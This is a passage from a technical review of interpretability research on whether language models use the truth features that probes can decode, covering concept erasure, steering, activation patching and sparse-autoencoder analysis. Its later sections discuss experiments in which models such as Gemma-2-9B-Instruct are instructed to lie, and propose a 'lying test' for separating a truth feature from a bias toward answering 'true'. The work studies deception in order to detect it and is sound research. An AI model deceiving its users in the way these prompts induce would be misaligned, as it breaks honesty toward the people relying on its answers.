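If a probe still gives a probability of 0.9 after the removal, the completeness score is only 0.2. The selectivity score depends on how much the removal changes the output of a probe for another property.

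Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The target property was the number of the subject, singular or plural, and the other property was the number of the noun nearer the verb. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses INLP's probes to switch the number to its opposite instead of deleting it, scored 1.00 and 0.72. They conclude that removal is far less reliable than switching. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same two measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but for interventions that change a property's value rather than remove it.

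These low scores don't prove that INLP left the information in place. Canby and colleagues trained their probes on unaltered activations and did not retrain them after the removal. As they suggest, a probe can give a confident reading for an activation unlike any in its training data, even if the information is gone. Switching the number of "boy" should produce an activation like the one for "boys", but removing its number should produce one that matches no English noun. Similarly, there may be no ordinary sentence whose activation lacks only information about truth.

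A probe trained before the feature was removed is still useful because the model's later layers have not been retrained either, and the experiment is about how those layers respond. It gives some idea of whether a component already adapted to the feature would still react. A new probe trained after the removal tests whether the information remains. To show that a model doesn't need a feature, a researcher should want both probes to fail.

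Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on the wrong features even when the right one would give perfect accuracy, which is one cause of poor selectivity. Common training methods tend to produce the probe that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Suppose the hardest cases have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first number records the property and the second records something correlated with it. A probe that uses only the first number separates them by 2, while one that weights both numbers equally separates them by about 2.8, so training tends to produce the second probe. Projecting out that probe's direction then damages the second number as well as the first.

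They tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use a property. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are common in contradictions. Removing this property should not have affected the classifier's accuracy. But whenever negation words were correlated with contradiction in the data used for INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation words.

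Stopping INLP after fewer rounds is not a safe remedy. In a test with artificial text, Kumar and colleagues found that the first rounds mixed the unwanted property into features that the classifier used. The original classifier had ignored this property, but by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the property shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

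LEACE doesn't train a probe, but correlations in the data affect it too. In the two-coordinate example, let k be 0, so that the model responds only to popularity (b) and ignores truth (a). Suppose that half the statements in the data for LEACE are true, half are popular, and truth and popularity agree for 80% of them. The average activation is then (1, 0.6) for true statements and (−1, −0.6) for false ones, and LEACE changes each activation from

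(a, b) to (0, b − 0.6a)

For a claim that is true and popular, b falls from 1 to 0.4, and the chance that the model affirms it drops from 98.2% to 83.2%. The output changes even though the model never used a. If truth and popularity had agreed for only half the statements, LEACE would have set a to zero and left b unchanged. A dataset for erasing truth therefore needs as many popular falsehoods as popular truths.

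The same example shows that making the averages equal doesn't remove all information about truth. The new value of b is 0.4 for 80% of the true statements and −0.4 for 80% of the false ones, so a rule that uses only its sign is right 80% of the time. The value is −1.6 for the remaining true statements and 1.6 for the remaining false ones. These large values on the wrong side make the averages equal, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gains nothing from b. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a score can still rank items better than chance after this kind of erasure. In the example, the AUROC is 0.64. Later layers are not limited to weighted sums, so they might be able to use the remaining information.

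### Four outcomes and what they justify

What a researcher can conclude depends on whether the information is gone and whether the output changed.

| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh probes fail | The model used the property or something removed with it. | The model didn't need the property at that layer for those prompts. |
| Fresh probes still succeed | Something that the removal changed matters to the output, but the full effect of the property remains unknown. | Nothing follows about use. |

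When the output changes, random removals and tests of other properties can help rule out unintended damage to the model. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, even if the removal was complete, because later layers may make up for the loss. This compensation, called the Hydra effect, can involve backup components like those that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, or a later layer that reconstructs the missing information.

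Elazar and colleagues found that BERT can reconstruct a feature after it has been removed. They removed information about part of speech from one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible in the input, the new probes were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than probes on the unaltered model. Removing it from a later layer reduced accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The layers after the edit could have recovered part of speech from the surrounding words or from traces that linear probes miss. Researchers should therefore train new probes on every later layer, not only on the edited one.

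Another safeguard is to erase the property at every layer. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser for the first layer, applies it, computes the next layer from the altered activations, and repeats this through the last layer. The erasers have to be fitted in sequence because each erasure changes the activations that the next layer produces. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.62. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.16. Scrubbing makes it harder for the model to compensate for the erasure, but it still removes only what linear probes can detect.

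If removing a feature leaves the output unchanged, the model didn't need that feature, but it may still have used it. When two features each carry enough information for the right answer, the model may normally use both and still answer correctly after either one is removed. Only removing them together would show that the model relies on them.

### Bracket sequences

Researchers can judge a removal more easily when they know which variables the task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The main models used 20 types of bracket and handled up to 10 levels of nesting. They chose the right type of closing bracket 98% to 100% of the time when the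 matching bracket had opened at least 10 positions earlier.

The researchers looked for three variables: the depth of nesting, which for ([{}]) goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0; the distance between brackets in the tree that describes the nesting; and the identity of the last open bracket. A probe identified the last open bracket perfectly. The probes for depth and distance were much weaker, and their readings had correlations of 0.67 and 0.35, respectively, with the true values.

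Removing the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing the two main distance directions had no effect either, whereas removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. To test whether the models use the last open bracket, Sharma and colleagues blocked the attention link through which a closing bracket gets information from its partner. In the harder versions, this lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. They conclude that depth and distance can be decoded from the models, but that the models don't need these directions to make their predictions.

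The timing of the removal makes this less convincing. Activation patching showed that the models retrieve the matching bracket in the attention step of the second layer. Restoring correct activations just before that step repaired none of the errors, while restoring them just after it repaired all of them. But the researchers trained their probes on the output of the final layer, so they seem to have removed depth and distance after the retrieval. When they instead removed the probes' directions inside the attention step, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They accept that attention probably uses these directions.

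A further result suggests that removing directions from the final layer was the wrong test. Sharma and colleagues also removed the direction for the last open bracket there, and this had a far smaller effect than blocking the attention link. The models certainly use that variable, so a small effect from removal at the final layer can't show that they don't use the others. The accuracy score may also miss a use of depth. At the maximum depth, the next bracket has to be a closing one, but the score measures whether the model matches the right bracket, not whether it predicts a closing one.

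The study is good evidence that a feature can remain decodable after the model stops using it, but much weaker evidence that the models never used depth or distance.

The researchers also trained small transformers on simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. In three of four models, blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the first layer carried part of the same information, so accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the link in both layers. Someone who had tested only the second-layer link might have concluded that the model didn't need the subject's number from that layer.

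### The difficulty of erasing truth

Truth features pose another problem because of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues described. The direction g marks truth in every sentence, while true and false swap places along q in negated ones. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and half of each kind are true. The differences along q cancel, so the average true and false activations differ by 2g, and LEACE will remove only the g direction.

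Unless q lies along g, the affirmative statements taken alone will still differ by sentence truth along what remains of q. A new probe trained only on affirmative statements could therefore succeed, even though one trained on the mixed set would fail. The later layers might use that difference too, since the activation also contains information about negation. A researcher would have to make the averages equal within each kind of sentence, not only across the whole set. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws a similar distinction between erasing a property overall and erasing it within each group.

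Experiments on truth itself have begun to show effects on answers. Tiwari and colleagues removed small groups of components instead of a whole direction. This changed up to 27% of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's True/False answers when the model was told to deceive, compared with 1% for random components. These changes alone don't show whether the model was using truth as a guide to the facts.

The pattern of changes can help distinguish the loss of a truth feature from general damage. In the two-coordinate example with k = 6, cleanly removing coordinate a makes the model affirm popular falsehoods and lowers its chance of affirming an unpopular truth from 88.1% to 1.8%. Claims that are both true and popular hardly change, because popularity still supports the right answer. If a removal instead made a real model equally worse on all these claims, general damage would be the more likely explanation.

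## Experiments that steer or swap a feature

Removing a truth feature can leave an activation that no ordinary sentence would produce. Steering and patching instead change the feature's value, ideally to one that a real sentence could have produced. If a model uses the feature to track what is true, shifting a false statement's activation toward those of true statements should make the model treat that statement as true.

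### Making a model accept a false statement

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an early test of this prediction on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote a prompt containing two labelled claims, that Tokyo is in Japan (TRUE) and that Hanoi is in Poland (FALSE), followed by a third, that Chicago is in Canada, for the model to label.

They first used activation patching to find where to intervene. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the last claim true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time, and measured the change in log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations that mattered were over the name of the city, over the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write the label.

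Changing the activation over the city's name probably just changes which city the claim is about. The activation at the end of the prompt already encodes the answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step directly to it, the top words were forms of "true". That leaves the statement's last word and full stop as the most likely place for a judgement about the whole claim, so they looked for truth directions there.

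One study compared two ways of finding a direction in a model's activations. The usual method takes the weights of a probe trained by logistic regression. The other subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The researchers then tested whether a direction learned from one kind of statement would also change the model's labels for another kind.

They measured the result with a normalized indirect effect. Let D⁺ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for true statements, D⁻ the same average for false statements, and D\* the average for false statements after the push. The effect is

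(D\* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

A value of 0 means the push did nothing, and 1 means the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. For example, if D⁻ is −0.6, D⁺ is 0.8 and D\* is 0.45, the effect is 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. Since these are averages, 0.5 could mean that half the labels changed completely or that all of them moved halfway.

Pushing activations along the truth directions made the models treat false statements as true, and pushing the other way made them treat true statements as false. The two kinds of direction classified statements about equally well, but the mean-difference directions changed the models' labels more.

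The experiment is good evidence that the models respond to something close to truth. A direction learned from both affirmative and negated statements about cities is less likely to mark probable text instead, because truth and probability conflict in the negated statements. For example, "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for the affirmative statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. The statements were simple and uncontroversial, however, so a direction that marked widely accepted claims would have passed the test too.

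### Steering answers to TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues tested a steering method called inference-time intervention on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They selected attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted those outputs toward the true side. This raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Strong steering also made the answers less helpful. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model can improve its score by declining to answer.

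Cho and colleagues steered the residual stream instead. They trained a probe on 200 TruthfulQA questions, then added multiples of its direction at one layer while the model answered the other 617. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest steering toward false and 52% with the strongest steering toward true, a difference of 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes before rounding. They repeated the experiment on five other models. The table shows how many points the error rate fell from the false extreme to the true extreme, so a negative number means it rose.

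| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Direction at right angles to the learned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. With 617 questions, the difference between two error rates has a standard error of about 2.8 points if the two runs are treated as independent. The differences for the Qwen models and the smallest Llama are too large to be chance. Gemma's could be chance, and the control directions moved its error rate at least as far in the opposite direction. The scoring was also crude, because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the reference list of correct answers than with the list of incorrect ones.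 Rewording an answer could therefore have changed its score.

Even for Qwen2-7B, the strongest steering toward truth corrected few errors, although a probe on the same layer distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.94. Either the model's representation of truth has little influence on its answers, or the probe's direction is a poor one to steer along.

Such a push may change something other than the model's belief about a particular claim. Marks and Tegmark made a model accept a particular false statement, as we would expect if they had changed its belief about that statement. In the TruthfulQA experiments, the model received the same push regardless of what it was writing. If the push had marked the current text as true, the model might have become more confident in its misconceptions, but it wrote fewer of them. In the two-coordinate example from the first section,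 this looks more like raising *k*, the weight that truth has in the output, than changing *a*, the truth of one claim. Steering may have shifted the model toward the kind of text in which people stick to the facts. That would influence truthfulness, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the model's beliefs about individual claims.

Cho and colleagues also tried swapping, using distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions such that exchanging their values between a correct and an incorrect answer reverses a prediction. They found that five or fewer directions were enough to reverse the prediction of a classifier they had trained on stored activations, and concluded that the causal signal has at most five dimensions. But they never ran the language model on the swapped values, so the result doesn't bear on what the model uses.

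### Why the best probe can be a poor push

A probe's weights distinguish true statements from false ones, but they can point in a very different direction from the one in which the activations of true and false statements actually differ.

Let Δμ be the average true activation minus the average false one. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, the covariance of the activations among statements of the same truth value. A probe with weights w separates the two averages by w·Δμ, and within each class its scores have the variance w·Σw. The best probe makes the separation large compared with this spread. Multiplying w by a constant changes neither the order of the scores nor the comparison, so we can fix w·Δμ at 1 and make w·Σw as small as possible. The solution satisfies Σw = cΔμ for some constant c, which means that

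w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

This direction is called the Fisher discriminant. It equals the mean difference only in special cases, for example when the activations vary equally in every direction.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is on average 1 higher for true statements, and the second has the same average for both, so Δμ = (1, 0). Each has a variance of 1 within each class, and their covariance is 0.8. Then

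Σ⁻¹Δμ ∝ (1, −0.8)

which is about 39° from Δμ. The second number is useful to the probe even though it contains no information about truth by itself. Most of the noise in the first number also appears in the second, so subtracting 0.8 times the second removes much of it. The gap between true and false stays at 1, while the standard deviation of the scores falls from 1 to 0.6. If both classes have a normal distribution, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

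Steering along the probe's weights, (1, −0.8), changes the second number as well as the first. If the later layers respond to the sum of the two, a push of length 1 along Δμ raises that sum by 1, but an equally long push along the probe's weights raises it by only 0.16. If the later layers gave the second number 1.25 times as much weight as the first, the push along the probe's weights would have no effect, even though the model would still be using the first number and the information about truth that it carries.

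Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix often recovers the mean difference. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along Δμ again. LEACE relies on the same distinction when it measures along one direction and subtracts along another. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park et al. prove more generally that one definition of a linear feature corresponds to probing and another to steering, and they identify a way of measuring angles and lengths that unifies the two.

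Logistic regression gives the discriminant direction when data is unlimited and the classes are normally distributed with equal covariance. With fewer examples than dimensions, it tends toward the direction that separates the classes by the widest gap, which Kumar and colleagues described. Marks and Tegmark show that this widest-gap direction also tilts away from the truth direction when another feature overlaps with it.

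### The best directions in three models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They studied a series of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes the direction adjust strongly for the covariance, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They expressed λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

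A stronger push along a direction usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that had equal side effects. They measured side effects by how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For truthfulness, they measured how much the push changed the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one on TruthfulQA. They also tested sentiment, using positive and negative reviews.

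In all three models and for both concepts, probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best much nearer the mean difference, with λ between about 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, steering along the direction at λ = τ moved the answers only 21% to 64% as far as steering along the mean difference did. For both concepts, the direction at λ = τ was about 63° to 76° from the mean difference, so most of each steering vector was unrelated to the difference between the classes.

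Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing were. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where steering along the mean difference did not make the answers more truthful.

The mean difference isn't always the best direction for steering, though. Removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompt cut the mean difference's effect in Gemma to about a third, and the direction at λ = τ then steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. The separation between the two best directions is the more reliable result. All these figures measure changes in likelihood, which may be too small to change the model's answer.

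The results by depth are even more directly relevant to whether models use what a probe can read. The table shows some of these results for Llama. At every layer, the push was a tenth of the activation's length.

| Layer (of 32) | AUROC for truth, best direction | Effect on truthfulness of pushing along the mean difference | Effect on sentiment of pushing along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
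| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 1.065 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.974 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 1.135 |

The two effects have different units, but their trends are clear. Truth is almost as decodable at layer 28 as at layer 10, yet the push has about a fortieth of the effect there. The effect on sentiment grows with depth, so late pushes can still change what the model writes. Sadeghi and Becker also did not find a much better direction for truthfulness at layer 28. The one they selected on half the test questions had less than twice the effect of the mean difference on the other half. The most likely explanation is that the model uses information about truth in its middle layers, and that this information then stays in the residual stream with little further effect. Someone who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone could therefore easily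 intervene too late.

If steering along a probe's weights doesn't change a model's output, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use information about whether a statement is true. It shows only that this direction was not enough at the layer and strength tested. The conclusion becomes more plausible if steering along the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements also fails at several layers, and if swapping in the feature's value from an actual statement with the opposite truth value changes nothing. Even then, copies of the information at other tokens may outweigh the edited one, so removing the feature everywhere would be a useful further test.

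### Pushes that work for the wrong reason

A successful intervention can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda pointed out in 2023 that swapping part of an activation can activate a normally inactive pathway, which is called the subspace illusion. Imagine an activation (c, s) that is (1, 0) for ordinary true statements and (−1, 0) for ordinary false ones. No later layer responds to c, but the later layers would make the answer "TRUE" more likely if s rose.

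Suppose an experimenter swaps only the component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1). Replacing the false statement's component with the true one's adds (1, 1) to the activation:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

After the swap along the diagonal direction, s is 1 and the model answers "TRUE". The swap changes the answer by producing a combination of values that never occurs in the model's normal operation, so it doesn't show that the diagonal direction carries the model's judgement. Swapping c alone has no effect, and neither does swapping s alone, since s is 0 in both statements, or swapping the whole activation.

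If replacing one component changes the output much more than replacing the entire activation at the same place, the effect probably doesn't reflect the model's normal operation. The risk is greatest when an experimenter searches for the direction with the largest effect, because this search favors directions that include an idle pathway. Using the mean difference is safer. In the example it is (2, 0), which doesn't change s and so correctly has no effect.

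A push can also work because it is too large. This is easier to judge if its size is given in multiples of the mean difference Δμ, since a push of exactly Δμ moves the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Even a push of normal size can produce an unusual activation if it changes one feature and leaves others at values that never occur with the new one.

Steering sometimes succeeds because the model was already close to giving another answer. Sadeghi and Becker asked the same three models factual questions, allowed them to say "I don't know", and sampled five more answers to each question. They then steered the models toward the average activation for questions that they had never answered correctly. Among wrong answers that recurred in at most two of the five samples, steering changed 44% to "I don't know" in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma. Among those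 that recurred in at least four, it changed only 5%, 4% and 2%. Random directions with the same side effect also changed the less certain answers more than the confident ones, though by much less overall. Steering can therefore change an answer that was nearly tied with another, even if the direction used has little to do with how the model arrived at that answer.

Finally, a direction may just raise the probability of the word "TRUE" after any sentence, which would still score well on the normalized indirect effect. Pushing both ways doesn't rule this out, because reversing such a direction would make "FALSE" more likely. Marks and Tegmark reduced the risk by intervening at the end of the statement, before the point where the model writes the label. A stronger test would reverse the labels, so that the prompt asks for "FALSE" after true statements. A push that makes the model treat a claim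 as true should then make "FALSE" more likely.

### Influence at a token where probes fail

Experimenters usually look for a decodable feature first and then test whether it affects the model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found cases where this order would miss activations that do affect the output. They studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into a grid of patches and uses one token for each patch plus a summary token. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles on a white background, which it learned to do perfectly.

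One comparison used an image with two objects and a copy with one of them removed. The researchers copied the activation for the remaining object from the two-object run into the one-object run. Although the object itself was the same in both images, making this swap in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. The activation must have contained information about the rest of the image.

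Linear probes did poorly at reading the count from object tokens in those layers. Their accuracy exceeded 90% in the final layers, where swapping the object tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes also read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that the model gathers information from the object tokens in the middle layers and writes it to the summary token, which then determines the answer. This would explain why swapping the summary token in earlier layers fails, since later layers still add information from the unaltered objects, which outweighs the edit. The count in the summary token may well contribute to the answer even when changing it is not enough to alter the result.

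The low probe scores in the middle layers are harder to interpret. The dataset had only 100 images for each count from 1 to 10, and three-quarters of them were used for training. A probe with 768 inputs and ten possible answers might have done better with more examples. The activations may also have carried only partial information about the count. Copying one object's activation from a three-object image into a run where that object stood alone raised the count to 2 but never to 3. An activation that indicates only "more than one object" can change the count without specifying the exact number.

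The model's task, counting shapes, was unrelated to truth, but the result suggests one way that studies of truth could go wrong. In the earlier example, the match between city and country and the word "not" could each influence the answer, even though a linear probe for truth might fail on either signal alone. By the time these signals combine into a single direction that clearly marks truth, the model may have finished using them.

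### Signals that reach the answer but do not decide it

A feature can also influence the output too weakly to change what the model says. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found this in four models that take speech as input. They tested prosody (the pitch, timing and loudness of speech), which can turn the same words into a question or a statement, or make them sound angry or neutral.

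The models answered in three conditions: with only a transcript, with the recording, and with a transcript that described the prosody in words. If a model used prosody fully, the recording should have helped as much as the description. In seven of eleven combinations of model and task, the recording helped less than the description, even though the relevant category was readable from the model's late layers. In the most extreme case, questions and statements were perfectly separable inside DeSTA2.5-Audio, but the model answered "statement" for every recording.

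To test whether the models could respond to this information, Peng and Nuchged added multiples of the mean difference between the two categories to the activation from which the model was about to answer. This moved the probabilities of the answer words in the expected direction in all 18 combinations they tested. They also swapped activations between recordings of opposite kinds. On one set of emotional speech, all 16 swaps had the expected effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, a swap from a neutral recording to an angry one raised the log-odds of "angry" by 1.3, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7.

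These results show that the late layers do not ignore the edited activation. They are less informative about prosody, because the researchers intervened at the layer where the model's output step best distinguished the two categories. The mean difference at that layer will usually already point toward one answer word and away from the other, so some movement toward the expected word was likely.

The most striking result has a similar limitation. In one test, Qwen2.5-Omni recognized 36.6% of angry recordings as angry without steering and 100% after a push of twice the mean difference. But the push was the same for every recording, whether or not the speaker was angry, and it was large enough to move the average neutral recording well past the average angry one. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that strong pushes biased the answer toward one category instead of selectively restoring the right one,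 and also made models mislabel some recordings of the opposite kind.

A better test would amplify the feature. If m is the midpoint between the two averages and v is a direction of length one along the mean difference, the experimenter would replace h with

h + β[(h − m)·v]v

where β sets the amount of amplification. This pushes angry recordings further toward "angry" and neutral ones further toward "neutral", using only what the activation already contains. If accuracy improved on both kinds, it would be good evidence that the model responds to the information correctly but gives it too little weight.

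The same test would suit the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. In the two-coordinate example with k = 1, amplifying *a* sixfold would lower a popular falsehood's score from 3 to −2. The model would then usually reject the falsehood, and it would be even more likely to affirm a popular truth. As with ordinary steering, success with *a* so far outside its usual range would not show that truth normally decides the model's answers.

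## Studies that decode and intervene on the same truth feature

In four studies from 2026, researchers read truth from a model's activations with a probe and then intervened on what they had found. Either method alone can mislead, because a probe may find a feature that has no effect on the model's output, and an intervention may change the output through something other than its target.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other datasets, and found it moderate. To test use, they steered models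 along the probes' directions, and they report that this reliably changed what the models did. Results for single heads were particularly encouraging. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

The results on accuracy, coherence and uniformity broadly agree with those of earlier decoding studies, so the conclusion depends mainly on the steering. But steering can reliably change a model's behavior without showing that the model uses the feature as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether a model that moves from false beliefs to true ones gets better at whatever task it is doing. On true statements, however, steering that merely favored the answer "true" would also look like an improvement. To rule this out, we need a task in which believing a claim should lead the model to deny it, such as lying.

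### The lying test

In the two-coordinate example, an instruction to deceive could make the weight on truth negative. If a real model lies this way, then pushing its truth feature toward "true" under such an instruction should make it output "false", whereas it should output "true" if the direction merely favors that answer.

| What the direction does | Effect of a push toward "true" on an honest model | Effect on a lying model |
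|---|---|---|
| Tells the model whether the claim is true | More "true" answers | More "false" answers |
| Favors the answer "true" | More "true" answers | More "true" answers |

Steering an honest model can't distinguish the two cases, because both predict the same change.

A real direction may do some of each. Let T be the part of a push's effect that depends on the model using the feature to choose between truth and falsehood, and let R be the part that favors the answer "true" under either instruction. If the instruction to lie exactly reverses T, the push changes the log-odds of "true" by

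R + T on honest prompts, and R − T on lying prompts

T is therefore half the difference between the two changes, and R is half their sum. If a push raises the log-odds by 3 on honest prompts and lowers them by 1 on lying prompts, T is 2 and R is 1. If it raises them by 3 on honest prompts and by 1 on lying prompts, T is 1 and R is 2. Log-odds are a better measure than changed answers because a push can shift a confident model's log-odds a lot without changing its answer.

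The test works only if the model really lies and the experimenter intervenes early enough. Once the model has combined the truth of the claim with the instruction, it needs only the resulting answer. An intervention at that stage may act on the answer even if the model used a truth feature a few layers earlier, so a negative result at one late layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use such a feature.

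A feature that tracks how widely a claim is believed could also pass the test, so the claims would have to include common misconceptions. A negative result doesn't always mean the feature has nothing to do with truth. A model might have a truth feature that always pushes it toward honest answers, while another mechanism overrides that feature when the prompt asks for lies. Such a feature would contribute to R even though it isn't just a bias toward one answer.

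### Splitting a truth probe into sparse features

Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a truth probe's direction affected a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements incorrectly and used Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction as the probe. The probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They divided it up with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

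h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on stay the same for every activation, and the numbers f₁, f₂ and so on show how strongly each one is present. For any given activation, most of these numbers are zero. Researchers call the directions sparse features and hope that each corresponds to something recognizable. The dictionary for layer 20 of this model has 16,384 of them. Since a linear probe computes a weighted sum, its score splits up in the same way:

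w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + f₃(w·d₃) + …

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·d, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in f would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%, though chance would have produced less than 1%.

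They then removed groups of features by subtracting their part of the sum from the activation. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of the model's answers. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13%, and removing 54 changed the 27% reported earlier. The effect peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answers the other way.

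Part of the gap between the shared features and the probe-only ones comes from how the researchers chose them. They selected the shared features partly because the output was sensitive to them, and excluded those features from the probe-only group. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. That check guards against features that happened to suit one set of statements, but it doesn't remove the advantage of selecting for an effect on the output. Still, sensitivity alone was not enough, as a comparison of groups of 16 features shows:

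| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features that lined up best with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | under 0.01 |

The first row changes how the study should be interpreted. A feature can align closely with the probe and still be almost absent from the activations. If w·d is 0.9 and f is typically 0.1, the feature adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while a feature with a w·d of 0.3 and an f of 2 adds 0.6. Ranking by w·d puts the first feature higher, even though it affects the score much less. For the first row, Tiwari and colleagues trained a selection method that took both numbers into account. The features it chose moved the probe's score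 the most and also changed the most answers.

So the parts of the direction that contributed most to the probe's predictions in practice also affected the model's answers. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, which shows that it does affect the output. The results support the paper's narrower conclusion, that a probe's weights alone do not show which features a model uses, better than they support the claim in its title, *Decodability is Not Causality*.

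The way the answers changed is more informative about belief. In a set of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. About 74 of the 90 changed answers therefore went from right to wrong, and 16 from wrong to right. So at least 70 of the changes must have been on true statements that the model had called "True", despite the instruction, and now called "False".

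If the model had been using these features to work out its lies, we would expect it to lie less reliably without them, but it lied more. Perhaps the features pushed the model toward honesty despite the instruction to lie. Or perhaps they simply pushed it toward answering "True", as the one-sided changes suggest. A simple bias toward "True" could also explain why most of the changes were on true statements. Removing the bias would change the least certain answers first, and for a model instructed to lie, those are probably its honest answers to true statements. The answers to at least 12 false statements also changed from "True" to "False", which the loss of a push toward honesty would not explain.

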